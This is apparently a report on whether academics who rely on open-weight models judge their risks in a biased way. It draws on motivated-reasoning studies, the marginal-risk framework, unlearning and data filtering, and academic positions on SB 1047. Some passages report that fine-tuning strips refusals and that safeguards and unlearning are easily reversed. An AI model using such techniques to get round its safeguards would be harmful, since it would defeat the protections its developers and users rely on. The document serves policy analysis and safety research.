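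Those defences could also affect the models available to the lab. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would affect some Chinese developers sooner than chip controls would, because those developers rely on other models' outputs for the later stages of training. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's improvements came from distillation. But if Chan is right, some upcoming Chinese models will be slightly worse than they would have been, perhaps including the small ones that academics download.

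The table lists what each kind of restriction would mean for a lab that fine-tunes models of 7 to 70 billion weights.

| Trigger | Proposals and their status in December 2026 | Direct loss | Main indirect risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size, cost or ranking | SB 1047: vetoed in 2024. China's draft: not final, but registration is in force | Almost none, unless a small model enters a top ten | Rules based on abilities replace rules based on size |
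| Country of origin | Hawley's bill: not passed. White House: no general ban, disclosure rule under discussion | Qwen and other Chinese models, repeated experiments, and possibly the lab's own fine-tuned versions | Universities avoid Chinese models before any ban applies |
| Harm from altered copies | SB 1047: vetoed. EU duties for major modifications: in force | None at the lab's scale, but serious if a rule had no minimum | Developers withhold weights or forbid fine-tuning |
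| Testing before release | EU duty above 10²⁵ operations: in force | Some delay, and weaker models for cybersecurity research | Small non-profit developers release less if the duty spreads to them |
| Publication of methods | China's draft: not final, with an exemption for published work | New training and efficiency methods from the largest developers | Companies publish weights but leave out how they trained them |

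## How a stake can change a judgement of risk

A professor whose lab runs on Qwen would lose something if her government banned Chinese models, so she has a reason to hope that open models are not very dangerous. That hope might make her underestimate the danger, or it might leave her estimate unchanged and affect only how much weight she gives to her own loss.

### Interest and bias

Suppose she supports releasing a model if the benefit is greater than the harm she expects the release to add:

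B > p × m × H

B is the benefit, p is the chance that someone uses a model like this one to do serious harm, and H is the size of that harm. A criminal could do some of the harm with a search engine or a closed model, so m is the share due to the release. The right-hand side is the marginal risk, averaged over the possible outcomes.

Take some invented figures in millions of dollars: B = 8, p = 0.05 and H = 1,000. If the release accounts for a fifth of the harm, the expected harm is:

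0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 10

If the release accounts for a fifth of the harm, the expected harm is 10. This is more than the benefit of 8, so a researcher should support a restriction. If the release accounts for only a tenth, the expected harm is 5 and she should support release. The expected harm equals the benefit when the release's share of the harm, m, is 0.16. Unless someone has carefully tested what people can do with and without the model, 0.1 and 0.2 are both guesses.

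The professor might accept the higher figure and still want the model released. Suppose university research accounts for 3 million of the 8 million in benefits, and she counts that part twice because it includes her own work. Her B is then 11 million, which is more than 10 million. Her stake is acting as an interest here, because it changes how she weighs the benefits while her estimate of the risk stays correct. If she gives her figures honestly, an official who cares equally about everyone can put B back to 8 million and reach his own conclusion.

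She is biased if she lowers p or m because B is high. She might settle on m = 0.1 because it would let her keep her models, while sincerely believing that the evidence supported it. The official cannot correct for this, because the figure she gives him is already wrong. Small changes can be enough. If she lowers p from 0.05 to 0.045 and m from 0.2 to 0.17, the expected harm falls to 7.65 and the comparison favours release, although a critic would struggle to object to either change alone.

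If the possible harm were $100 billion, she would have to believe that m was below 0.0016 to support release, which she would find much harder to justify to herself. Bias is therefore most likely to change the outcome when the decision is close.

### Evidence that people believe what suits them

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed several decades of psychological experiments and proposed an explanation that most later work builds on. In it, people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can find a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memories for facts and rules that support the conclusion and don't notice that the search is one-sided. A professor who wants open models to be harmless might easily remember the times her own model failed at a simple task, and never consider what a better-equipped criminal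 could do with a larger one.

One of Kunda's own experiments, from 1987, resembles the professor's situation. People read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the health risks as serious. Men who consumed a lot and men who consumed little did not differ in this way. Kunda concluded that the women who doubted the article did so because it threatened them.

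She compared women with men to answer an old objection to this kind of research. In an earlier study, smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on smoking. But the smokers may already have believed that smoking was fairly safe, and it is reasonable to be sceptical of a report that contradicts what one believes. Men presumably had the same beliefs about caffeine as women, so those beliefs could not explain why only the women doubted the article. That assumption could be wrong, since women who drink a lot of coffee may have read more about its effects on women than men have.

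In a later experiment, Kunda and a colleague gave people a detailed description of a study on caffeine and disease. Those with a reason to reject the study listed fewer strengths in its methods and rated the methods as less sound. But they still rated the strong parts of the study above the weak ones, so their bias had limits.

Of all the evidence, these experiments apply best to academics. Nobody paid the coffee drinkers to doubt the article, and they stood to lose something they already enjoyed. The main difference is that a professor knows much more about AI than a typical coffee drinker knows about medicine, and has to defend her views to other experts. Kunda found considerable evidence that people reason more carefully if they expect to justify their judgements to others, though in some experiments only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. Expertise does not fully prevent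 biased reasoning. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan, who studies how people's values affect their beliefs about risk, points to research in which expert scientists sometimes judged evidence by whether it supported an exciting conclusion they hoped was true.

### What happens when people are given a side

A stronger way to separate motives from earlier beliefs is to assign the motives at random. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and others did this in a series of bargaining experiments, and *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the version they published in 1995. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One participant played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a small bonus for coming within $5,000,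 and then the pair tried to agree on a settlement. Some pairs learned their roles before they read the testimony, and others only afterwards.

Learning their roles before reading the case made pairs less likely to settle. Participants who read it as the motorcyclist seem to have noticed different things from those who read it as the driver, even though they would have earned money for guessing the award accurately. On average across the series, motorcyclists predicted an award almost twice as high as drivers did.

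Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, then tested a remedy on 98 business students. After reading the case, half of the students had to list the weaknesses in their own side. Among pairs who had not made the list, the motorcyclist's prediction of the award exceeded the driver's by an average of $21,783, and 35% failed to settle. Among pairs who had, the average gap was $4,676 and 4% failed to settle. The actual award was $30,560. Babcock and colleagues had previously tried telling people about the bias, but this had no effect because people expected their opponents to be biased and thought they were immune themselves.

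These results call for some caution. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment on computers. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a statistical analysis that weighed the new data against the old favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication successful. The 1995 study was probably right about the direction of the effect but overestimated its size. Ahumada, Chen and colleagues found much the same when they repeated three well-known experiments on how people excuse selfish choices. One replicated fully, while the other two, including one about self-serving beliefs, broadly held up with smaller effects. In a much larger attempt to repeat psychology experiments of all kinds, described by the blog Replication Index, only 35 of 97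 significant results (36%) appeared again. The sample was small, according to the blog, so the rate for psychology in general may be higher or lower.

More information does not necessarily reduce the effect of a stake. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found that background information about a dispute made negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome more self-serving, presumably because each side had more facts to choose from. The literature on AI risk is large and ambiguous, so a professor who has read all of it may just be better at defending the answer she prefers.

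*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes the same effect outside the laboratory, in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side argued from salaries in comparable districts and tended to choose districts that suited its case. Anyone who estimates m must also choose a comparison. An open model adds little compared with the best closed model and more compared with a search engine, and either comparison can be reasonable, depending on which tools criminals can get. A researcher who wants a low m can choose the comparison that produces one and defend it with good arguments, without falsifying anything.

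Unlike these student negotiators, academics have no opponent, and nobody assigned them a side. The students also played their roles for less than an hour, while an academic may have relied on open models for years. That longer experience could strengthen the effect or give her time to discover her mistakes.

### Professionals and payment

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) suggests that a stake can affect people's judgement even when they are trained to be objective and nobody pays them to take a side. Supporters of open release might cite both conditions as reasons to trust academics' judgement of open models. In the study, 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms judged five difficult cases that the accounting rules did not settle. Half imagined that the company in the case had hired them, and half that an outside investor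 had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The auditors had reason to be careful, since all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, a firm that closed after a criminal conviction, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

In the next experiment, 112 members of the public took part in groups of four, playing the buyer and seller of a company and an adviser to each. The advisers gave a public opinion of the company's value and then a private one, which only the experimenters saw. They earned extra money if the private figure came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. The sellers' advisers privately put the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The bias appeared even among advisers paid a flat $9, who had nothing to gain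 from a partisan answer. Paying advisers according to the result did not significantly change the bias.

The advisers knew that their role had affected them but underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought they had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. A third experiment varied how well the advisers knew their clients. The bias appeared even when advisers and clients never met, and getting to know the client did not significantly increase it.

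So a judgement made without a fee isn't necessarily neutral. But the finding about pay is weaker than it may seem, because Moore and colleagues divided only 56 advisers among three kinds of payment and two roles. With about nine people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Moore and colleagues think the advisers' obligation to a client with known wishes explains the bias better than money does. This makes the study a poor match for academics, because a professor who downloads Llama has no client. Meta doesn't know who she is and cannot dismiss her. The people she feels responsible to are more likely to be her doctoral students, whose projects depend on the model. A professional who works for one side is a closer match, and the bias is not limited to auditors. According to *More Than a Feelin'*, psychologists who believe the prosecution has hired them give defendants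 higher risk scores than psychologists who believe they are working for the defence. It also describes a study in which law students in mock court competitions came to see the evidence as strongly favouring the side they had been randomly assigned.

### Industry-funded drug trials

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on how interests relate to research findings, because most reports of clinical trials name their funders, which lets researchers compare trials that a drug company paid for with trials that it did not. In 2017, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 such comparisons covering more than 8,000 trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the review's results as the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports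 that a previous Cochrane review of 48 papers found that company-sponsored studies were more likely to report that a drug worked and to recommend it, and less likely to find harms.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives more recent figures for trials with at least some company funding. Where companies were the only funders, 92% of the trials favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% where they shared the cost with others. The odds ratio is 2.9, but this does not mean favourable results were almost three times as common, since most trials in both groups were favourable.

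Not every review finds this pattern. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, which covered 67 trials of bacteria and related ingredients in infant formula, found no significant link between a trial's funder and its conclusion. But only 11 of the trials declared funding from outside industry. Seven of these (64%) had positive conclusions, compared with 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials (80%). With so few trials, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the review is only weak evidence that funding had no effect.

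Drug trials are a poor guide to what academics think about open models, because a drug company often does more than pay. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared cholesterol drugs with one another or with other drugs. Only 20 of the 95 trials with declared industry funding explained the sponsor's role, and in 19 of those 20 the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed the data or helped to write the paper. A sponsor with that much control can get a favourable result without influencing the researchers' judgement, for example by choosing a weak competitor for the comparison. Companies may also pay mainly for trials of drugs that already look promising.

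Meta does not commission or edit papers on the risks of Llama. Supplying a drug for free is the nearest equivalent to publishing free weights, but the cholesterol study counts free supply together with analysis and writing, so its figure doesn't isolate any effect of free supply. A drug company can refuse to supply a critic next time, but anyone can download an open model, including the developer's critics. Less is known about how industry money affects basic science, which is closer to most academic AI research than a drug trial is.

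### Explanations that don't involve bias

People who already believed in openness may have chosen to work on open models, which would make them less worried than other experts from the start. Babcock and colleagues could rule out this kind of selection because they assigned roles at random, but professors are not randomly assigned to work on open models.

Academics also learn from the models they use. A researcher who has seen a small model invent references and fail at basic arithmetic will probably think it of little use to a criminal. Even if she is right about that model, she may be wrong about one with 2 trillion weights that she has never run. Experience can also affect how hard people look for evidence. Autor's notes describe an experiment in which students played detectives and questioned suspects in a staged theft. Some believed that 80% of suspects were guilty, others only 20%.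 This strongly affected whom they judged guilty, although neither group gained from a particular answer. A researcher who expects a model to be harmless may likewise stop testing it too soon.

Colleagues can also influence a researcher's judgement, even if she uses no open models herself. Computer scientists routinely share code, and reviewers increasingly expect it. If a young researcher's department regards restrictions as an attack on science, she may adopt the same view without thinking much about p or m. Moore and colleagues cite experiments in which people's judgements moved towards the known preferences of those they had to answer to.

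Finally, academics may know more about the benefits. A legislator who has only used a chatbot might put B at 8, while a professor who has seen open models used for medical notes, minority languages and safety research might put it at 12. If she is right, release is the better choice even with m = 0.2, and her knowledge has improved the decision. But she may know much less about H than a specialist in biological weapons or computer crime.

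These explanations predict different things, so researchers could test them.

| Explanation | What it changes | What one would expect to see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interest | The weight on her own part of B | She gives the same p and m as people with no stake but reaches a different conclusion |
| Motivated reasoning | p or m | Her estimate of the risk falls when a rule threatens the models she uses, but not when it threatens only other people's |
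| Choice of field | Nothing, because the view came first | She held the same view before she began to use open models |
| Familiarity with weak models | p and m | Her estimate rises after she works with a much stronger model |
| Colleagues' norms | Any of the figures | Her view is closer to her department's than her own use of open models would predict |
| Knowledge of benefits | B | Outsiders raise their own B when she describes the uses |

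Professors with four GPUs would be useful for testing motivated reasoning, because a ban on Chinese models would disrupt their work, but a rule restricting only very large models would barely affect it. If they call both rules unnecessary because the risk is exaggerated, their own loss probably doesn't explain their view of the second rule, unless they expect it to lead to stricter rules later.

### What can be inferred from a stake

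Evidence about groups rarely settles whether one person is biased. Suppose the auditors' role caused the whole difference between 21% and 29%, and made nobody stricter. Then of every 29 approvals by auditors working for the company, 21 would have happened anyway and 8 would be due to the role. Someone who picked one of these approvals at random and blamed it on bias would be wrong almost three times out of four. Dismissing a professor's view because she uses Llama is the same kind of guess, with less evidence.

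A researcher's stake matters less if she publishes her tests and her choice of comparison, because critics can then check them. A legislator who cannot check her judgement should trust it less, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose he initially thinks a release is as likely to be dangerous as safe. An expert with no stake calls 90% of safe releases safe, but also 20% of dangerous ones. If she tells him this release is safe, the odds that she is right are 90 to 20, so he can be about 82% confident. An expert who depends on open models leans towards release, and calls 95% of safe releases safe, but also 50% of dangerous ones. If she tells him the release is safe, he should be only about 66% confident.

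He should still give it some weight. If the dependent expert calls a release dangerous, he should be about 91% confident that it is, slightly more than the 89% he could have if the neutral expert said so, because she has spoken against her own interest. The real discount may be smaller than in this example, which assumes that a stake raises the rate of false assurances by 30 percentage points, whereas the auditors' role raised their approval rate by eight.

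The legislator should also be careful about relying on how many professors agree. Ten professors who share a stake or the same training may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who share neither.

Babcock and colleagues' students became less biased when they wrote down the weaknesses of their own case. Warning them about bias had no effect. A journal could ask authors who depend on open models to list the best reasons for thinking that m is higher than they claim, to choose their comparison before they see the results, and to disclose their dependence. Conflict-of-interest statements usually cover money and employment, so a lab that pays nothing for its models has nothing to declare. If authors disclosed this dependence in papers on AI risk, somebody could eventually compare the findings of dependent and independent authors, much as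 Cochrane did with drug trials.

### Closed laboratories and researchers who study AI risk

A company that sells access to a closed model has the opposite stake, so it is tempted to overestimate p or m. With the figures above and a true m of 0.1, release is the right decision, but an estimate of 0.17 would reverse it. Anyone who discounts professors' judgements because of their stake must also discount those of this company's employees, probably by more. The employees have salaries and often shares at risk, and they answer to an employer whose preferences they know, so they resemble Moore and colleagues' auditors much more than professors do.

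A closed laboratory can test models stronger than any that professors and other outsiders can download, and it may have good evidence of danger that it cannot safely publish. This is the worst case for legislators, because they are being asked to trust people who have the best information but also a large stake in the answer. Legislators could ask for an independent evaluator who is allowed to see the tests.

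Companies also have stakes on both sides of the debate over open models. Nvidia benefits from open models, and a Google employee who warned about the dangers of open weights would help Google's closed model, Gemini, and hurt its open one, Gemma.

Researchers whose grants pay them to study catastrophic risks from AI have a stake in those risks seeming large, since a funder has little reason to renew a grant for a problem that turned out to be minor. Explanations other than bias apply to them as well. People who were already worried are more likely to enter the field, and their colleagues are usually worried too. Spending their days thinking about the worst cases may teach them more about H than anyone else knows, or make unlikely events seem likely. Kahan warns in Discover that people who see motivated reasoning only in those who disagree with them may be showing it themselves, which also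 applies to a professor who thinks that only the risk researchers are biased.

Many of these researchers also need open weights, for instance to test how easily fine-tuning removes a model's refusals. A restriction would take away the weights they study, but it would also confirm that their subject is important. Nobody can predict which stake will influence them more, and neither will matter much to some of them.

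Experts' stakes can bias them in different directions, which a legislator can use when weighing their estimates. If a closed laboratory's engineer and a professor who depends on open models separately put m near 0.1 for the same release, he has better reason to believe that estimate than if a dozen professors had agreed on it. If the two disagree, he can at least ask each of them what they compared the model with.

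## How academics have assessed the risk of open release

In February 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared malicious uses, and many prominent researchers criticised the decision. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, suggested that the two sides of the debate disagreed about three things: whether misuse was a greater danger than a few rich laboratories controlling the technology, whether withholding a model achieves anything if another group will soon publish a similar one, and whether much more dangerous systems were coming. A researcher who thought GPT-2 harmless could still approve of OpenAI's caution as practice for later models.

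### The marginal-risk framework

Five years later, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues tried to replace such general beliefs with evidence about particular harms. The paper came out on 27 February, about a week after NTIA asked the public more than 50 questions about open models. According to Stanford HAI, Kapoor and colleagues blamed the disagreement on imprecise claims about what openness does.

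Kapoor and colleagues propose assessing one kind of misuse at a time, in six steps. The table follows one of their examples, automated vulnerability detection, in which software searches other programs for security flaws.

| Step | What the assessor works out | Their answer in early 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how | Lone hackers, small groups or state-backed attackers look for flaws to exploit |
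| Existing risk | How much harm people can do without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free, and need to find only one flaw |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Layers of security, defenders' own searches, and rewards for people who report flaws |
| Marginal risk | What open models add | No known case of criminals succeeding with one, and closed developers would also struggle to tell a malicious search from a legitimate one |
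| Ease of defence | How well defenders could respond | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What could overturn the answer | Defenders might lose their advantage in tools, fail to invest in them, or face models that help attackers much more |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but their framework does not always favour open release. When they applied the same steps to faked sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found a considerable marginal risk. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but open image models allowed non-experts to make them, and anyone could fine-tune the models to depict a particular person. Many of these models ran on a phone or laptop. People had already been harmed, and the researchers saw no easy defence.

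Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of the dangers of open models and found that six had not fully covered the steps. One had shown that an open model could give accurate information about viruses that might cause a pandemic, but that information was already on the internet. They cite two other studies in which language models did not give significantly better access than the internet to the information needed for a biological attack. They add that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but is not enough to show that open release adds risk.

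### Where judgement enters

Several of the answers in the six steps depend on judgement, so two honest people can follow the steps and disagree. A researcher's stake in open models could influence those judgements and therefore the result.

The choice of baseline alone can decide the result of a risk assessment. Before OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well. The best models came within five points of the estimated score of a human expert. gpt-oss-120b therefore added very little to what people could already download, but compared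 with having no AI, it gave anyone who could run it nearly expert answers on this test. A good test score doesn't mean that a novice could carry out the laboratory work.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that OpenAI concluded gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than other existing models, and calls this standard a moving target. Closed developers make similar arguments, as Anthropic did when it defended Fable 5 by pointing to the open-weight Kimi K2.7. If everyone reasons this way, open and closed developers can each justify a release by pointing to the other's equally capable models.

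Kapoor and colleagues mostly place the burden of proof on supporters of restrictions. They advise policymakers to consider further measures once research has reduced the uncertainty, if it shows that the marginal risk is large enough. Developers would keep publishing weights in the meantime, so academics who depend on open models would keep their access. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the benefits of open models is also thin, and call the economic benefits "largely undocumented". But they propose six steps for testing claims of harm and nothing as detailed for claims of benefit.

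Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, are more cautious about open models that approach the abilities of the best closed ones. They argue that a lower level of dangerous ability should trigger extra precautions for these models, because developers lose control of them on release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a wider "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

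Assessments of risk also depend on how far ahead the assessor looks. Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 assessment of cybersecurity risk assumed that better models would not dramatically favour attackers. If Anthropic's report is right, by 2026 an open model could find the flaws that had led the US government to suspend Fable 5. That doesn't prove that criminals have used the model, but the 2024 assessment needs to be checked again before anyone relies on it.

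Assessors can improve the forecast by testing closed models. The US government's comparison of GLM-5.2 suggested that open models are about six months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, today's best closed models give a rough idea of what anyone will be able to download next year. However, the comparison covered general ability, so it doesn't measure marginal risk.

Some assessments leave out scenarios in which AI systems take control from humans. Kapoor and colleagues describe these scenarios as speculative, and they acknowledge that their framework cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk greater than closed release does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears.

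Leaving a risk out is reasonable if there is little to say about it, but readers can easily mistake the omission for a low estimate. In the Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models*, one of the 2024 paper's co-authors correctly reported that there was not enough evidence to characterise the marginal risk. A legislator who only partly remembers this might think that researchers looked for a risk and found it small.

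A lack of reported misuse is also less reassuring for open models than for closed ones, because no single company can see how people use an open model. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that criminals are using a certain model, but nobody has reported a case. If the model is closed and its developer would detect and report such use 60% of the time, the lack of reports should lower the official's estimate to about 29%. If the model is open and investigators would find out only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. These detection rates are invented, but the rate for open models is very likely lower.

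### Irreversible releases and moving baselines

Because nobody can take back published weights, waiting can be better even when a release looks worthwhile. In the previous section's example, a release had a benefit of $8 million, and the expected harm was $5 million if the model accounted for a tenth of the damage or $10 million if it accounted for a fifth. If those two shares are equally likely, the average harm is $7.5 million, so releasing the model immediately has an expected net benefit of $0.5 million.

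Now suppose that a test could reveal which figure was right. The developer would release the model only if the harm was 5, for a gain of 3, and would otherwise keep it closed and gain nothing:

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5

Testing first is therefore better if the loss from delay is less than 1. With a closed model, the developer could have offered the service immediately and shut it down if the test went badly.

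Kapoor and colleagues list irreversibility among the five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones, but none of the six steps in their framework assesses the value of waiting. They state that the framework is too incomplete to determine whether a model should be released, because it doesn't weigh the benefits against the risk or count what society loses if the developer keeps the weights private. A professor whose project is waiting for the weights may well consider the delay more harmful than an official does, and she may be right.

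The most common criticism concerns what happens after many releases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the 2026 report, compares it to a frog in slowly heating water. Suppose that criminals could cause $100 million of damage a year with the tools of 2023, and that each new model adds 5% to what they could do just before its release. A rule that allowed any release adding less than 10% would allow every one of them. After ten releases the damage would have reached:

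$100 million × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ $163 million

After twenty it would be about $265 million. To address this, the 2025 report recommends that companies or regulators decide how much risk is tolerable before they measure what each model adds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that most mature safety-critical industries already use fixed criteria of this kind, while AI organisations do not even share a baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state whether they compare a model with the technology available before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available.

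GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes marginal risk as generally a sensible measure, but notes that some companies' safety policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects on moral grounds. It argues that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering people's lives, and that developers should cooperate to avoid building unacceptably dangerous systems at all.

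Kapoor and colleagues' paper partly answers this criticism. Their framework lets assessors use older technology, closed models or even a hypothetical alternative as the baseline instead of the latest models. An assessor could therefore use the technology of 2023 every time, but the framework doesn't require it. Kapoor and Bommasani have since helped to write the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which repeats the warning that small increases add up. This is only weak evidence that they accept the criticism, because the report's disclaimer says that it does not necessarily represent the views of individual contributors.

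A fixed baseline can also overstate the harm a new model does. If thousands of people have already downloaded Kimi K2, blocking a similar model prevents little harm, but an assessor who compares the new model with the tools of 2023 will blame it for damage that would have happened anyway. The newest baseline is therefore right for a company deciding on a single release but poor for a legislature, because a law also affects the later releases that will become new baselines. An academic who opposes a general restriction because the latest model adds little risk has shown only that blocking that model would achieve little.

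### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Academics who want open weights with less risk have a strong reason to hope that developers can make models safe before publishing them. Evidence that this works is mixed so far. Users can undo refusal training, so researchers are looking for more durable safeguards.

Researchers can train a finished model to lose certain dangerous abilities, an approach called unlearning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists reliable unlearning as a goal for future research. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Stephen Casper of MIT and 21 co-authors report that other researchers have repeatedly reversed the effects of existing methods, including some designed to prevent this, with less effort than the inventors' own tests suggested. The methods that were harder to reverse tended to damage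 the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Developers can also filter the pretraining data, for example by removing documents about dangerous biology. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. Filtering also appears to withstand retraining for longer than other safeguards. One team's filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. But filtering was ineffective in a study of gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues can't fully explain the difference, partly because developers often don't publish how much data they removed.

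Filtering seems to work best on a whole field of science. It is less effective at removing narrow topics or changing general behaviour, such as how often a model produces abusive text. A model that has never learned about a subject can still answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook or scientific paper. Nobody yet knows how well filtering would work in cybersecurity, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

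Filtering would hinder university research more in some fields than in others. A microbiologist might find a filtered model much less useful, while a linguist would probably notice no difference. To study filtering properly, a university group would need a published recipe and enough GPUs to pretrain one model with the filter and one without. Kyle O'Brien, who led one of the studies with favourable results, co-wrote *Open Technical Problems*. Such overlap is common in reviews of small fields, but it makes replication by other groups more valuable.

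### Hazards that researchers found with open weights

Much of the evidence about the dangers of open models comes from researchers who had access to the weights. The weights let outsiders modify a model as an attacker might and measure what changes. Tse and colleagues count this among the benefits of open release, and Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek R1 gave independent safety researchers a model nearly as good as the best closed ones. Researchers have also discovered some weaknesses without the weights, through companies' fine-tuning services.

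*Open Technical Problems* cites evidence that modified open image models have already become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse. This supports what Kapoor and colleagues said in 2024 about fake sexual images. It also weakens the claim that open release adds no risk, even if that claim holds for language models.

Casper and colleagues also looked at what developers report about safety. They identified the ten organisations with the most downloads, as of October 2025, that had released large models that year, and read the documentation for each one's most popular model or model family. Six of the ten mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing the effects of deliberately retraining its model, gpt-oss, for harm. None mentioned training the model to resist such changes, or releasing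 it in stages. Developers may have taken precautions they didn't describe. Still, Qwen and Gemma, which many university groups use, were among the models with the briefest accounts.

Most academics can't run the largest open models. According to Tse and colleagues, the risk of misuse of these models comes mostly from well-resourced attackers, because others can't afford to run or retrain them. University researchers may therefore find that small models are fairly harmless but learn little about the large models that a hostile government could use.

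The authors' affiliations show some of their interests.

| Assessment | Who wrote it | Funding or support it names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kapoor and colleagues | 25 people, more than half of them at universities. Seven worked at Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla AI, EleutherAI or the Open Source Initiative | Schmidt Futures, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and a Stanford grant programme |
| *Open Technical Problems* | 22 people, from universities including MIT, Stanford and Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute, Hugging Face, the Center for AI Safety and others | No funder in the acknowledgements |
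| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Mainly researchers at universities and non-profits. Reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Hugging Face, Meta and OpenAI | The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, ran the secretariat |
| Tse and colleagues | Five people from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and three from Z.AI, which publishes the GLM models | The two organisations developed it together |

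The 2024 paper had 25 authors. Seven worked for organisations that publish, host or promote open models, and none worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The paper includes a disclaimer that the authors' views do not necessarily reflect their employers' positions. It does not include information on how far the university authors' own research relied on open weights.

Bommasani, Klyman, Longpre and Henderson signed both the 2024 framework and the later *Open Technical Problems*, which describes at length how people misuse open models and how poorly the safeguards work. This is good evidence against the accusation that dependence on open models makes academics conceal their dangers. It does not rule out a subtler bias, because a researcher can describe the hazards accurately and still be too optimistic about fixing them. Safety researchers also gain publications and grants by finding hazards,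 so reporting one is not always against their interest.

Casper and colleagues treat the dangers as technical problems and hope that better safeguards will prevent a backlash against open models. They favour a mixture of open and closed models and say that it is unclear how much risk open ones add. But they accept that publishing the weights of some models might enable serious misuse, even with safeguards. That conclusion is less convenient for academics who need the weights, and their research on these dangers faces threats besides release restrictions. *Open Technical Problems* reports that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise not to take legal action against researchers who test their safeguards in good faith, and that some even put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

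## What academics have signed and told surveys

SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to assess and limit severe risks, divided academics in the summer of 2024. Professors published letters and articles on both sides before Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. A researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, told TIME that no existing model was large enough for the bill to cover, so nobody would have lost a model already in use. Many academics still objected because they expected companies to publish fewer models in future.

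### Academics against SB 1047

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, made the best-known objection to California's AI bill. In a Fortune commentary, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill…* (Li, 2024), she wrote that the bill would "hamstring academic AI research". She argued that universities needed open models to train students and already had far less data and computing power than large companies. If the government ever gave them enough to train large models of their own, the bill would cover those too. She also thought the bill would slow innovation and punish developers for misuse they could not foresee, while doing nothing about bias or deepfakes.

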